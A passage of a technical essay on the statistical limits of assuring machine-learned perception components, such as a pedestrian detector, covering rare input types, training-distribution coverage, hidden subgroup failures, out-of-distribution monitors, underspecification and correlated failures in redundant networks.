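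Learners manage with far less data because they assume much more than smoothness, for example that a pedestrian's position in the image does not affect the answer. Such assumptions reduce the number of cases the data must cover. L is also an assumption, because no finite set of examples can prove that it is large enough, although two nearby examples with very different answers can prove that it is too small.

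### Rare types of input

The cube calculation weights every region of the input space equally, whereas the probability of failure on demand weights inputs by how often they occur. A detector could cover the common cases well and miss only rare ones. The useful quantity is then the probability that the next encounter is of a type missing from the training set.

If one encounter in 20,000 is with a person pushing a bicycle after dark, a random sample of 20,000 encounters has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Any one such rare type of encounter hardly affects average performance, but there may be thousands of them.

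Irving Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate the total probability of all the missing types, which Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, call the missing mass. Consider n + 1 independent encounters. The last one is of a new type exactly when its type occurs only once in the whole list. Any of the encounters is equally likely to be the last, so the chance of a new type is the expected number of types that occur once, divided by n + 1. In practice the estimate is

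(number of types seen exactly once) / n.

The fraction of n recorded encounters whose type appears only once estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type. On average this estimate is slightly too high, by less than 1/n. If 69 types appear once in 10,000 recorded encounters, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is about 0.69 per cent.

More data reduce this chance at a rate that depends on the tail, meaning how quickly the types become rarer. With 1,000 equally common types, 10,000 encounters would leave a chance of less than 0.005 per cent. If instead the tail is heavy, and the k-th most common type has a probability proportional to 1/k², the formulas in Ben-Hamou and colleagues give a missing mass of about 0.69/√n after n encounters.

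| Encounters in the training set | Types seen once | Chance that the next encounter is of a new type |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69 | 0.69% |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 0.069% |
| 100,000,000 | 6,910 | 0.0069% |

Each hundredfold increase in data cuts the chance only tenfold. To reduce it to one in 10,000, a project would need about 48 million independent encounters.

For a learner that only memorises, this chance is also the error rate. In a model by Hutter, summarised in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), each example has a single feature, and the learner answers correctly only if that feature has appeared before. In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), the error in this model falls as the inverse square root of the number of examples for the same 1/k² tail. The power law fitted a word-classification task reasonably well but not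 perfectly. A learner with a suitable inductive bias can do better, because it may also be right about types it never saw. The missing mass is therefore the share of encounters in which the learner must rely on what it learned from other types.

An engineer has to decide which differences separate one type from another, because the data do not settle this. Finer distinctions make more of the input space look unseen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) gives an example using recordings from body-worn sensors. Splitting 14 activities by sensor tilt and intensity of movement produced 78 distinct states. With still finer distinctions, about 95 per cent of the probability was in states with fewer than five examples. The datasets were small, one of them containing 1,533 five-second recordings from two people, so the percentage itself means little for a large driving dataset. But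 the shortage existed without any change in conditions between training and use, and that problem does carry over.

The tail of the distribution is also uncertain. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator of the missing mass, the total probability of outcomes absent from the sample, can be accurate relative to its size for every possible distribution. The Good-Turing estimator is accurate in this sense for heavy tails but not for some lighter ones. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazardous situations have a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown ones may be economically infeasible, even when all the evidence about known hazards is good.

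### Real tasks are not random

Critics of Wolpert's theorem have mostly objected to its uniform average, which treats every labelling of the unseen inputs as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because no number of earlier examples would help predict a new label. They keep a weaker conclusion, which doesn't need the average, that every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

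In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested how far real tasks are from random ones using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Random labels have no short description, and the researchers proved that no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough set of them. But using trained networks, they compressed the real labels of image datasets, and of most tabular datasets they tried, to well below the size that random labels would need.

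Networks also favour simple answers in settings they were not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tabular data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and convolutional networks learned them well even though neighbouring pixels had no spatial relation. Language models gave simple number sequences much higher probability than complex ones, and untrained models with random parameters also favoured simple sequences. Wilson, a co-author, argues that larger networks often have a stronger preference for simplicity, so one flexible learner can suit many tasks and dataset sizes.

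In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert replies that he never claimed real tasks are uniformly distributed. He uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms. The same counting argument applies to distributions over tasks, so an algorithm that does better than average under some distributions does correspondingly worse under the others. Showing that real tasks are not uniformly distributed therefore does not show which algorithm suits them. Wolpert adds that arguments from program length assume a distribution that favours short programs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has given no reason to put any probability distribution on possible worlds, and that the burden of proof is therefore his.

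An assurance case can leave that dispute open, because both sides accept that a learner succeeds where its bias suits the task. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's solution is to treat most standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a model that the user supplies, and to justify the algorithm relative to that model. An engineer then has to defend an assumption about pedestrians and cameras, but not that nature is regular in general.

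The evidence on simplicity only partly supports such an assumption. The preference for simple rules that makes learning possible across so many tasks can also produce a detector's worst errors. For example, a short rule such as "upright on two legs" could compress the labels well and have an excellent average score, yet miss every wheelchair user.

### Why a test score still counts

Test results can still be informative despite Wolpert's theorem, as Roos, Grünwald and colleagues show in *Generalization to Unseen Cases* (2006). They compared off-training-set error with ordinary error, which also counts inputs that repeat a training example. The two differ by at most the probability that a new input is a repeat, which is probably small if a large sample contains few repeats. For a dataset of 4,177 shellfish with no repeats, they calculated a difference of at most 0.038 with 95 per cent confidence.

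Two camera images are practically never identical, so a held-out test of the pedestrian detector already measures its error on unseen images. Wolpert objects that results like those of Roos and colleagues fix the task and average over possible samples, while an engineer has one sample and doesn't know the task. The two positions are compatible. If labels were coin tosses, a detector would pass a test of 1,000 new images without an error only once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. Roos and colleagues rely on such flukes being rare, while Wolpert's theorem describes what to expect on the remaining images after one has occurred.

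If the test images come from the operational profile, a held-out test can therefore measure the detector's average error without any assumption about its inductive bias. It cannot show which untested images the detector gets wrong.

### Learners that succeed in the limit

Some learners are consistent, which means that their error approaches the lowest possible value as the data grow without limit, whatever the task. On this view, inductive bias is a handicap that shrinks as data accumulate. A lookup table is a simple example. If inputs fall into countably many types, each with one right answer, the table will eventually contain every type that keeps occurring, and its error will tend to zero.

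Consistency is compatible with the textbook theorem. A consistent learner improves on every task if it gets enough data, but for any given number of examples, it still does badly on some task. Sutherland concludes more generally that if a hypothesis class can label arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every possible way, no learner can guarantee a given accuracy, with a given confidence, after the same number of examples on every task in that class.

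The rare-type calculation shows how slow the improvement can be. *Learning Curve Theory* shows that if the k-th type has probability proportional to 1/k¹⁺ᵃ, the error falls as n^(−a/(1 + a)). With a = 1, this is the square-root rate in the table. With a = 0.1, the exponent is −1/11, so a hundredfold increase in data reduces the error by only about a third, and a tenfold reduction takes 10¹¹ times as much data. The lookup table is consistent for every a > 0, but its error can fall arbitrarily slowly as a approaches 0.

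A proof that a learner is consistent does not establish how much data is enough to make a car safe to sell. To estimate that amount, a developer must assume something about the task, such as the total probability of rare situations.

### Scale in place of built-in structure

The most practical objection comes from computer vision. The vision transformer, introduced by Google researchers in 2020, did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but matched or beat them after pretraining on about 300 million. It apparently learned from data whatever it needed in place of the convolutional networks' built-in rule about position.

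This shows that enough data can make up for a missing architectural restriction in average accuracy. It does not show that the transformer works without inductive bias, since its designers still chose the patches, the training method and the pretraining data, and larger networks may have stronger preferences than small ones. The two kinds of network could also have equal average scores but make different errors.

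Researchers have recently disagreed on how far the lesson extends. Much of their work concerns equivariance, in which a model's output changes in step with its input. If a molecule rotates by 30 degrees, for example, the predicted forces on its atoms should rotate by the same amount. Developers can build equivariance into the architecture, or train an ordinary network on rotated copies of the training data and hope that it learns the rule.

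Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, compared architectures on predicting the interactions between atoms. Error fell as a power of data, parameters and computation, and the exponent was larger in magnitude for equivariant models, so their lead grew with scale. To illustrate with invented exponents, a hundredfold increase in data reduces an error proportional to n⁻⁰·³ by a factor of 4.0, and one proportional to n⁻⁰·² by a factor of 2.5. If scale could fully replace built-in structure, the gap should have narrowed.

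That study covers one scientific task with an exact physical symmetry. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) reviews evidence for and against building in symmetry, including work which suggests that exact symmetries may hold models back as data grow. It also reports that one way of building in equivariance makes accuracy improve faster with more data, while training on rotated copies can be more accurate when data are scarce. It advises against any general rule. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons did not separate the effect of a symmetry from the difficulty of the task. In theory, a symmetry that gives each input |G| equivalent versions should reduce the data needed by a factor of |G|, for example by four if the right answer is the same after every quarter turn.

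For assurance, the difference between exact and approximate symmetry may matter more than gains in accuracy. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), training on copies of the data in every orientation closed the gap in task performance but never made the symmetry exact. Developers often cover only part of the range of orientations, and a plain network's architecture does not extend the learned pattern to the rest.

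*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes a network that classifies quivers, which are networks of arrows between numbered points. By design, its answer cannot depend on the numbering. The measured deviation under renumbering was exactly zero, and the property holds for any parameters, even before training. After training on 800 quivers with seven or eight points, the network correctly classified 99 of 100 quivers with nine points. The design guaranteed only that renumbering the points would not change an answer, so the answer could still be wrong.

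### Average error and individual inputs

A formula from Pal and colleagues, rewritten in terms of the probability of failure on demand, shows what additional data can and cannot achieve. Let U be the probability that an encounter is of a type absent from the training set. Then

pfd = (1 − U) × (error rate on seen types) + U × (error rate on unseen types).

Suppose, generously, that the pedestrian detector makes no errors on types it has seen. To meet its limit of one miss in 10,000, it must keep U times its error rate on unseen types below 0.0001. With the heavy tail above and 10,000 training encounters, U is 0.0069, so the detector may miss at most 1.4 per cent of pedestrians of unseen types. With a million, it may miss at most 14 per cent. With 100 million, U is below the limit, so the detector would meet its requirement even if it missed every pedestrian of an unseen type.

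More data therefore make the inductive bias matter less for average error, but it still affects how a learned component handles individual inputs and rare cases. The detector trained on 100 million encounters could meet its numerical limit and still miss every person of a type that never appeared in those encounters.

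## What "within the training distribution" does and does not guarantee

Engineers often limit claims about a learned component to inputs "within the training distribution", assuming that the component is reliable there and may not be elsewhere. The phrase has at least four meanings, and an input can meet any of them and still get a wrong output.

The boundary of the distribution is also vague. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows this with photographs brightened in steps. A network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent on the originals to 80, 55 and then 38 per cent, but no step was clearly the point where the photographs left the distribution.

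### Four meanings of the phrase

A detector whose ODD includes rain and every light level from noon to a street-lit night may encounter a pedestrian with an umbrella at dusk.

| Meaning of "within the training distribution" | Does the umbrella scene qualify? |
|---|---|
| Every parameter is inside the range that defines the ODD | Yes |
| The scene is inside the support, the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce | Yes, if the recording cars drove in the rain at dusk |
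| The scene is in a region of high density, where training examples are common | No, if only one demand in 1,000 involves an umbrella at dusk |
| The scene is close to an actual training example | No, if the cars never recorded anyone like this |

A dataset can cover the full range of every parameter and still miss most combinations of values. If an engineer divides each of ten parameters into three bands, three well-chosen images can include every band of every parameter, but there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of bands. A dataset can therefore contain dusk scenes and umbrellas but no umbrella at dusk. Even the range of a single parameter can contain gaps. In *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, Gu and Easwaran (2019) trained a network on 40 points of a sine curve between 0 and 5 and ten points between 10 and 15, then tested it between 5 and 10. The network fitted the curve very badly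 there, although every test input was inside the overall training range.

The training data may not match the ODD either. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They defined the ODD partly by ranges for six parameters, such as distance and roll angle. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, or 64 per cent, fell inside those ranges.

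The support is closest to what people usually mean by "within distribution", which is that the training distribution could plausibly have produced the input, even if the training set contains nothing like it. A finite dataset does not determine the support, so an engineer has to argue from how the data were collected that an input lies inside it. If the cars recorded only on dry days, the umbrella scene is inside the ODD but outside the support.

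Density depends on which variable the engineer uses to describe the input. Suppose that pedestrians are equally common at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, so that half of them are more than 55 metres away. Because apparent height is inversely proportional to distance, that half occupies only 9 per cent of the range of heights in the image. Nearby pedestrians are therefore sparse when described by their height in pixels, although they are as dense as any others when described by their distance in metres.

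Pixel-by-pixel comparison can be a misleading measure of how close an input is to the training data. By that measure, the training image nearest to the umbrella scene may show the same street at dusk with nobody in it, and so have the opposite label. A network can even misclassify an image it was trained on, as one of Guérin and colleagues' networks did with 127 of its 50,000 training images.

### Why images rarely lie between training examples

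"Within" suggests that a new image lies between the training images, as 24 m/s lies between 20 and 30 m/s. In geometry, a point lies between others if it is inside their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. The hull of two points is the line segment joining them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. An image is also a point, with one coordinate for each pixel value.

New points from the same distribution usually fall outside the hull when there are many coordinates. Consider n training examples and one new example, and look at a single coordinate. The new value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values, so it is the largest or the smallest with probability 2/(n + 1). A point inside the hull cannot exceed the training range on any coordinate. If the d coordinates are independent, the chance of staying within all the ranges is

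(1 − 2/(n + 1))ᵈ.

With 10,000 examples and 100,000 coordinates, the probability is about two in a billion. The formula exaggerates the effect for real images because their pixel values are not independent.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found the same effect in theory and in real data. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to be inside the hull of the examples only if there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is about 11 trillion when d is 100. They also examined the features a trained network computes from ImageNet photographs. With ten of its 512 features, 90 per cent of the test images were inside the hull of the training images, but the share fell to 26 per cent with 20 features and 1 per cent with 30.

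These test images came from the same collection as the training images, so they were within the distribution but outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same point about independent draws from one distribution, and attributes the effect to high-dimensional volume concentrating near the boundary. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that networks nearly always extrapolate in this geometric sense, and that being inside the hull does not explain their accuracy.

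The main reply is that the relevant space has fewer dimensions. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) examined small networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs. A second network could compress the activity of each network's last hidden layer from 128 numbers to eight, and sometimes four, with almost no loss of accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images were inside the convex hull of the training examples. With 16 numbers, only about half were inside, and being inside the hull did not reliably predict whether the network was right. Distance to the nearest training example was a better predictor in most of the cases tested.

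This reply supports the common view that networks do best near their training data, but it gives an engineer less assurance than it seems to. Training creates the compressed space, so two images are close in it when the network responds to them similarly. From the front, a person under an umbrella can look like a round sign on a post. If the detector represents the two alike, the image of the person lies close to many training examples, all labelled "no pedestrian".

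### When the smoothness assumption fails

The National Academies committee's smoothness assumption concerns inputs interpolated between training examples. The committee says it uses "interpolate" informally, and the assumption can fail in several ways depending on what the word means.

Interpolating between two images by averaging their pixels may not produce a possible scene. Averaging an image of a pedestrian at the left kerb with one of a pedestrian at the right kerb produces two transparent pedestrians, not one in the middle of the road. Interpolating between scene parameters, such as position and light level, makes more sense. Even then, the right answer can change abruptly between similar scenes. A life-size photograph of a person on a bus shelter looks much like a person standing in the shelter, but a detector should classify only the real person as a pedestrian.

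The assumption is also hard to use in regions without training examples. Gu and Easwaran note that a classifier's decision boundary there may depend wholly on inductive bias, but the classifier may still be highly confident. In their example of a wall-following robot, a classifier was almost 100 per cent accurate on its training samples and 66 per cent accurate on test samples, many of which came from regions the training samples did not cover.

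Finally, a network can be less smooth than its task. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions with radii of 1 and 1.3. Each input was a random point on one of the spheres, and the network had to identify which one. The right answer depends only on distance from the centre, and the spheres are 0.3 apart.

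A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search then started from random points on the inner sphere and moved along its surface in whatever direction increased the loss. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The data are spread evenly over the sphere, so these errors were inside the support of the distribution and in a region as dense as any other.

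Geometry explains part of the result. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator, so a small cap of errors around one pole extends almost to the equator and comes near most points. If μ is the error rate and n the number of dimensions, the greatest possible average distance to an error is approximately

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.23 for one in ten million. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the distance.

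The network's inductive bias also mattered. Gilmer and colleagues trained a "quadratic network", which squares its internal values, a form that suits spheres. With 50 million training points, it learned a perfect solution. With one million, it again made no errors on 20 million random test points, but well over half of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs. On a typical input, the wrong coefficients cancelled out.

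Later work limits what the experiment implies for cameras. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that produces a robust classifier for the two spheres. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the geometric bound probably does not, by itself, explain the small alterations that fool practical image classifiers, since real images may have more structure than points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues had already found that, on handwritten digits, a network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3, although a different arrangement of errors with a rate of 1 per cent would have put them at 6.59. The spheres experiment still shows that millions of error-free tests are compatible with errors close to most inputs.

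### From average accuracy to one pedestrian

Suppose that people with umbrellas at dusk account for 0.1 per cent of demands, and that the detector misses all of them and nobody else. Missing the whole group lowers its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, to 99.9 per cent, and would produce about ten misses in a test of 10,000 demands.

A strict limit on the average miss rate gives such a group some protection. As with unseen types of encounter, the detector can miss at most a fraction pfd/p of a group that makes up a share p of demands. With the illustrative limit of one miss in 10,000, that is 10 per cent of a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of demands. If the group makes up 0.01 per cent or less, the detector can miss every member and still meet the limit.

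A probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001 is an average over the whole mix of demands, so it is a poor guide to the risk for any one pedestrian. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same images, so it will miss a particular run of images every time or never. Someone who crosses the same road under the same umbrella every wet evening could therefore face a far higher risk, and a guarantee for that person would need further assumptions.

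Training can make these differences worse. The National Academies committee explains that statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases in return for doing better on common ones. It concludes that this is partly why learned components fall short of safety-critical standards.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

The best-documented examples come from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subgroups within a labelled class. The paper examines a published type of model that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition.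 The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Drains were present in 80 per cent of cases, so treated patients dominated the overall score. The model performed worse on untreated pneumothorax, which is life-threatening, than on treated cases, which are usually benign.

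Performance can differ between subgroups even when no such device is present. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1 per cent of all fractures but only 90 per cent of subtle ones. Subtle fractures were 6 per cent of the total but, on these figures, nearly a third of those it missed.

Later studies have searched for subgroups automatically. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, grouped images by visual features and by the classifier's predictions. On chest X-rays, they repeatedly found groups where the classifier's accuracy was below 60 per cent, while it was about 90 per cent for most groups. Grouping patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex did not reveal these weak groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match recorded attributes.

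In Bissoto and colleagues' study, the classifier was only 5 per cent accurate on one group of skin images. The group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so nearly all the errors were false alarms. Malignant lesions are rare in the dataset and the method grouped images partly by prediction, so any group made up mainly of images the classifier called malignant would have low accuracy. The 5 per cent figure may therefore exaggerate how far those lesions share a visual trait that confuses the classifier.

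Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, avoided that problem by ignoring predictions and grouping chest X-rays only by how the image signal was distributed between coarse patterns and fine detail. The classifier's performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and class mix, sometimes nearly twice as much. Three of the four test collections came from sources that the training data did not cover, so a change of hospital may account for some of the variation.

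### Shortcuts that hold throughout the distribution

Relabelling the test set could expose the chest drain shortcut because the shortcut fails in 20 per cent of cases. A shortcut that never fails in the data is harder to find. Suppose the detector's developers stage all their pedestrian scenes with volunteers, and every volunteer wears a reflective vest for safety. If nothing else in the recordings has such a vest, the rule "report a pedestrian when there is a vest" is correct for every input that the training distribution can produce.

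If people and vests always appear together in the training distribution, a network that detects people by their vests will pass any test drawn from that distribution, however large. It fails only on inputs that cannot appear in the test, such as a person without a vest, so more recordings of volunteers in vests would not help. The network's inductive bias determines whether it relies on the vest, the human figure or both, and its preference for simple features favours the vest.

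The shortcut would be harmless on roads where every pedestrian wore a vest. It becomes dangerous when a pedestrian has no vest, like the person with the umbrella, who is inside the ODD but outside the support. The National Academies committee describes a real case in which a system for telling bears from dogs treated background snow as evidence of a bear.

The committee recommends tests that replace the background or alter irrelevant parts of the input. These tests can work because they use images that the training distribution would not produce, such as a photo of a volunteer whose vest a tester has digitally removed. But someone must first suspect that the component relies on the vest, or have a tool that shows which parts of the image influenced the output.

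### Why a detector of unfamiliar inputs misses these errors

Many designs add an out-of-distribution detector, a monitor that rejects inputs unlike the training data. A perfect detector accepts every input within the distribution, so it stops none of the errors the learned component makes on those inputs.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect monitor, which used the known origin of each test image to flag every unfamiliar one. In 18 experiments, the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object that the network had no label for, so the network always misclassified them and the monitor caught every one of those errors. But in most of these experiments, the monitor still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately misleading versions of familiar ones.

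*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many real monitors, unlike a perfect one, measure whether an input produces unusual internal features or an unconfident output, which is not the same as whether it comes from another distribution. They can therefore catch some errors on familiar inputs, but they still miss confident errors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that monitors based only on a network's output became much worse at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones when the network had misclassified the familiar images.

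Monitors that use a network's internal features may also miss something new in the input, because the network may not represent it. The committee describes deep networks as "lazy" because they learn to represent only what the training task requires. If that task never required a detector to represent umbrellas, its features may be almost the same with an umbrella as without one. Halimi and colleagues similarly argue that training tends to suppress the irregularities that cause failures.

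Dario and colleagues' monitor for unfamiliar inputs measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image, rather than learned features, and rejects any image with an extreme value. The umbrella scene would probably pass, since ordinary dusk scenes have similar values.

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs can also stop a system that is working safely. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of the new settings, the pole stayed up even though the motion was very different from the motion in training.

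Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches. Dario and colleagues include a monitor meant to do this. For each box that the network draws around a supposed runway, it compares the features behind the box with those from correct detections in training. A monitor built this way for the pedestrian detector would have nothing to compare when the detector missed someone, because there would be no box. A runway is always in view within the landing system's ODD, so an empty result is a warning there, but on a road an empty result is usually correct.

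## Equally accurate models that differ, and models that fail together

If the detector misses the pedestrian with the umbrella, another network might detect that person, even if developers trained it on the same images with the same settings. Training starts from random parameter values and usually presents the examples in a random order. Both depend on a random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. Because the seed affects the network's outputs and is not data, it is part of the inductive bias, but developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another.

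### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out tests from the training distribution. Developers often treat such models as equivalent, but their differences may appear only in service or in a stress test, which examines behaviour that the held-out test does not cover.

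D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy was 75.9 per cent on ordinary test images, give or take 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated images it was 19.7 per cent, give or take 2.4 points, a spread 24 times as wide. The ordinary scores were so similar that a developer could make almost no use of them to choose a network that would cope better with pixelation. The researchers also found underspecification in medical-imaging models.

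Pixelated images are unlike the training data, but the networks also disagreed on ordinary test images. On average, a pair of networks gave different labels to 16.0 per cent of those images. Researchers call such conflicts between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), models fitted to the same data can disagree often if training involves chance and the model class is not convex. A class is convex if the average of any two of its functions also belongs to it. Quadratic curves form a convex class, and fitting one to the stopping distances involves no chance, so every refit gives 36 m at 24 m/s. Networks of a fixed size are generally not a convex class.

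### How often equally accurate networks conflict

The most thorough recent measurements come from medicine. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of the 20 combinations of five kinds of medical image and four network architectures. The 50 networks started from the same pretrained parameters, except for random values in the last layer. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks from the best network for the same combination.

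Even so, the 50 networks in a group did not always agree on a diagnosis. At least one gave a different diagnosis from the others on 1.2 per cent of blood-cell images in the most consistent combination, and on 50 per cent of breast ultrasounds in the least consistent. Any two networks would disagree less often than this, because an image counts if even one of the 50 differs, but the figures do show how many patients could have received a different diagnosis because of a random seed.

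Choosing the network with the best validation score did not solve the problem. Networks that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images, and the network the researchers used to tune the training settings was no better than the rest.

Greater accuracy usually brings more agreement, because two networks that are both right must agree. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small network with a larger one of the same family, accuracy on retinal scans rose from 86.7 to 91.1 per cent, and the share of scans on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On abdominal CT images, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points and the share with full agreement fell by 0.6 points. Although this net change was small, 5.4 per cent of the images moved into or out of full agreement.

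### Evidence about a procedure and evidence about a network

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) distinguishes the probability that a particular program fails from the average of that probability over all the programs that a population of programmers might write. For a learned component, the average is over all the networks that a training procedure might return.

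An assurance case has to support a claim about the particular network in the car. Evidence about the training procedure supports that claim only weakly, and testing the network directly is much more informative. If 50 networks from one procedure all pass a stress test, for example, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that another network from that procedure would fail the test with a probability below 5.8 per cent.

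Retraining therefore creates a new component, even if the developers change only the seed. If one of D'Amour and colleagues' networks replaced another with the same accuracy, the answers for up to 8 per cent of all the test images could change from right to wrong, and an equal number from wrong to right. Developers call such changes churn. The average score does not show churn, so each retrained network needs its own test results, including results for the subgroups that matter.

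Some evidence still applies after a model is retrained. The output of the network for classifying quivers does not depend on how they are numbered, whatever the network's parameters are, so retraining cannot remove that property. Evidence about how a project collected and labelled its images also remains valid if the images stay the same.

A strict limit on errors reduces churn. If two pedestrian detectors each miss at most one demand in 10,000, they can differ on at most two in 10,000. But the old detector might miss everyone pushing a bicycle after dark, while the new one detects them all but misses every wheelchair user.

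### Why separate networks fail on the same inputs

D'Amour and colleagues' figures show that installing two retrained networks to catch each other's errors helps less than it seems to, because the networks share most of their errors. Each network was wrong on 24.1 per cent of the ordinary test images, and two networks disagreed on 16.0 per cent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so that can happen on at most 16.0 per cent of images. The two error rates add up to 48.2 per cent. Subtracting 16.0 leaves at least 32.2 points, which must come from images that both networks got wrong, each counted twice. Both were therefore wrong on at least 16.1 per cent of the images, which is two-thirds of each network's errors. If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 5.8 per cent.

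Some of these shared errors may be faults in the labels. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) treats an example as an outlier if none of the good models can predict its label, and proposes correcting it. In a safety-critical project, someone would have to inspect each such image before changing its label, because a mislabelled shadow and a pedestrian whom every network misses would both meet that definition.

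Eckhardt and Lee worked out how shared difficulty affects redundancy. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of all possible versions that fail on it. Here the versions are the networks that different seeds would produce. Choose two versions independently. On a given x, the probability that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile gives

P(both fail) = Σₓ OP(x) · θ(x)² = μ² + σ²,

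where μ is the mean of θ, which is the average pfd of a single version, and σ² is its variance across inputs. The second equality holds because the mean of any squared quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance.

The formula reduces to μ², the value for independent failures, only if the variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally difficult. Choosing the versions independently does not make their failures independent, because they receive the same inputs and some inputs are harder than others. The formula gives the average over all pairs, so a particular pair may do better or worse.

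### Two channels at one miss in 10,000

Suppose the emergency brake has two camera networks, or channels, and acts if either reports a pedestrian. Each misses one demand in 10,000, a pfd of 10⁻⁴. If their failures were independent, both would miss on 10⁻⁸ of demands. If 30 per cent of each channel's failures occur on demands where the other also fails, both miss on 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ of demands, which is 3,000 times as many.

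A few hard demands are enough to cause this. Suppose one demand in 3,000 is hard, meaning that 30 per cent of networks miss it, and no network misses any other demand. The pfd of one network is then 0.3/3,000 = 10⁻⁴, and the probability that two networks both fail is 0.3²/3,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁵. The table extends the calculation to three networks.

| Arrangement | Probability of a miss if failures are independent | Probability of a miss if one demand in 3,000 is hard |
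|---|---|---|
| One network | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Two networks, brake if either reports a pedestrian | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Three networks, brake if any reports a pedestrian | 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three networks, brake if at least two report a pedestrian | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

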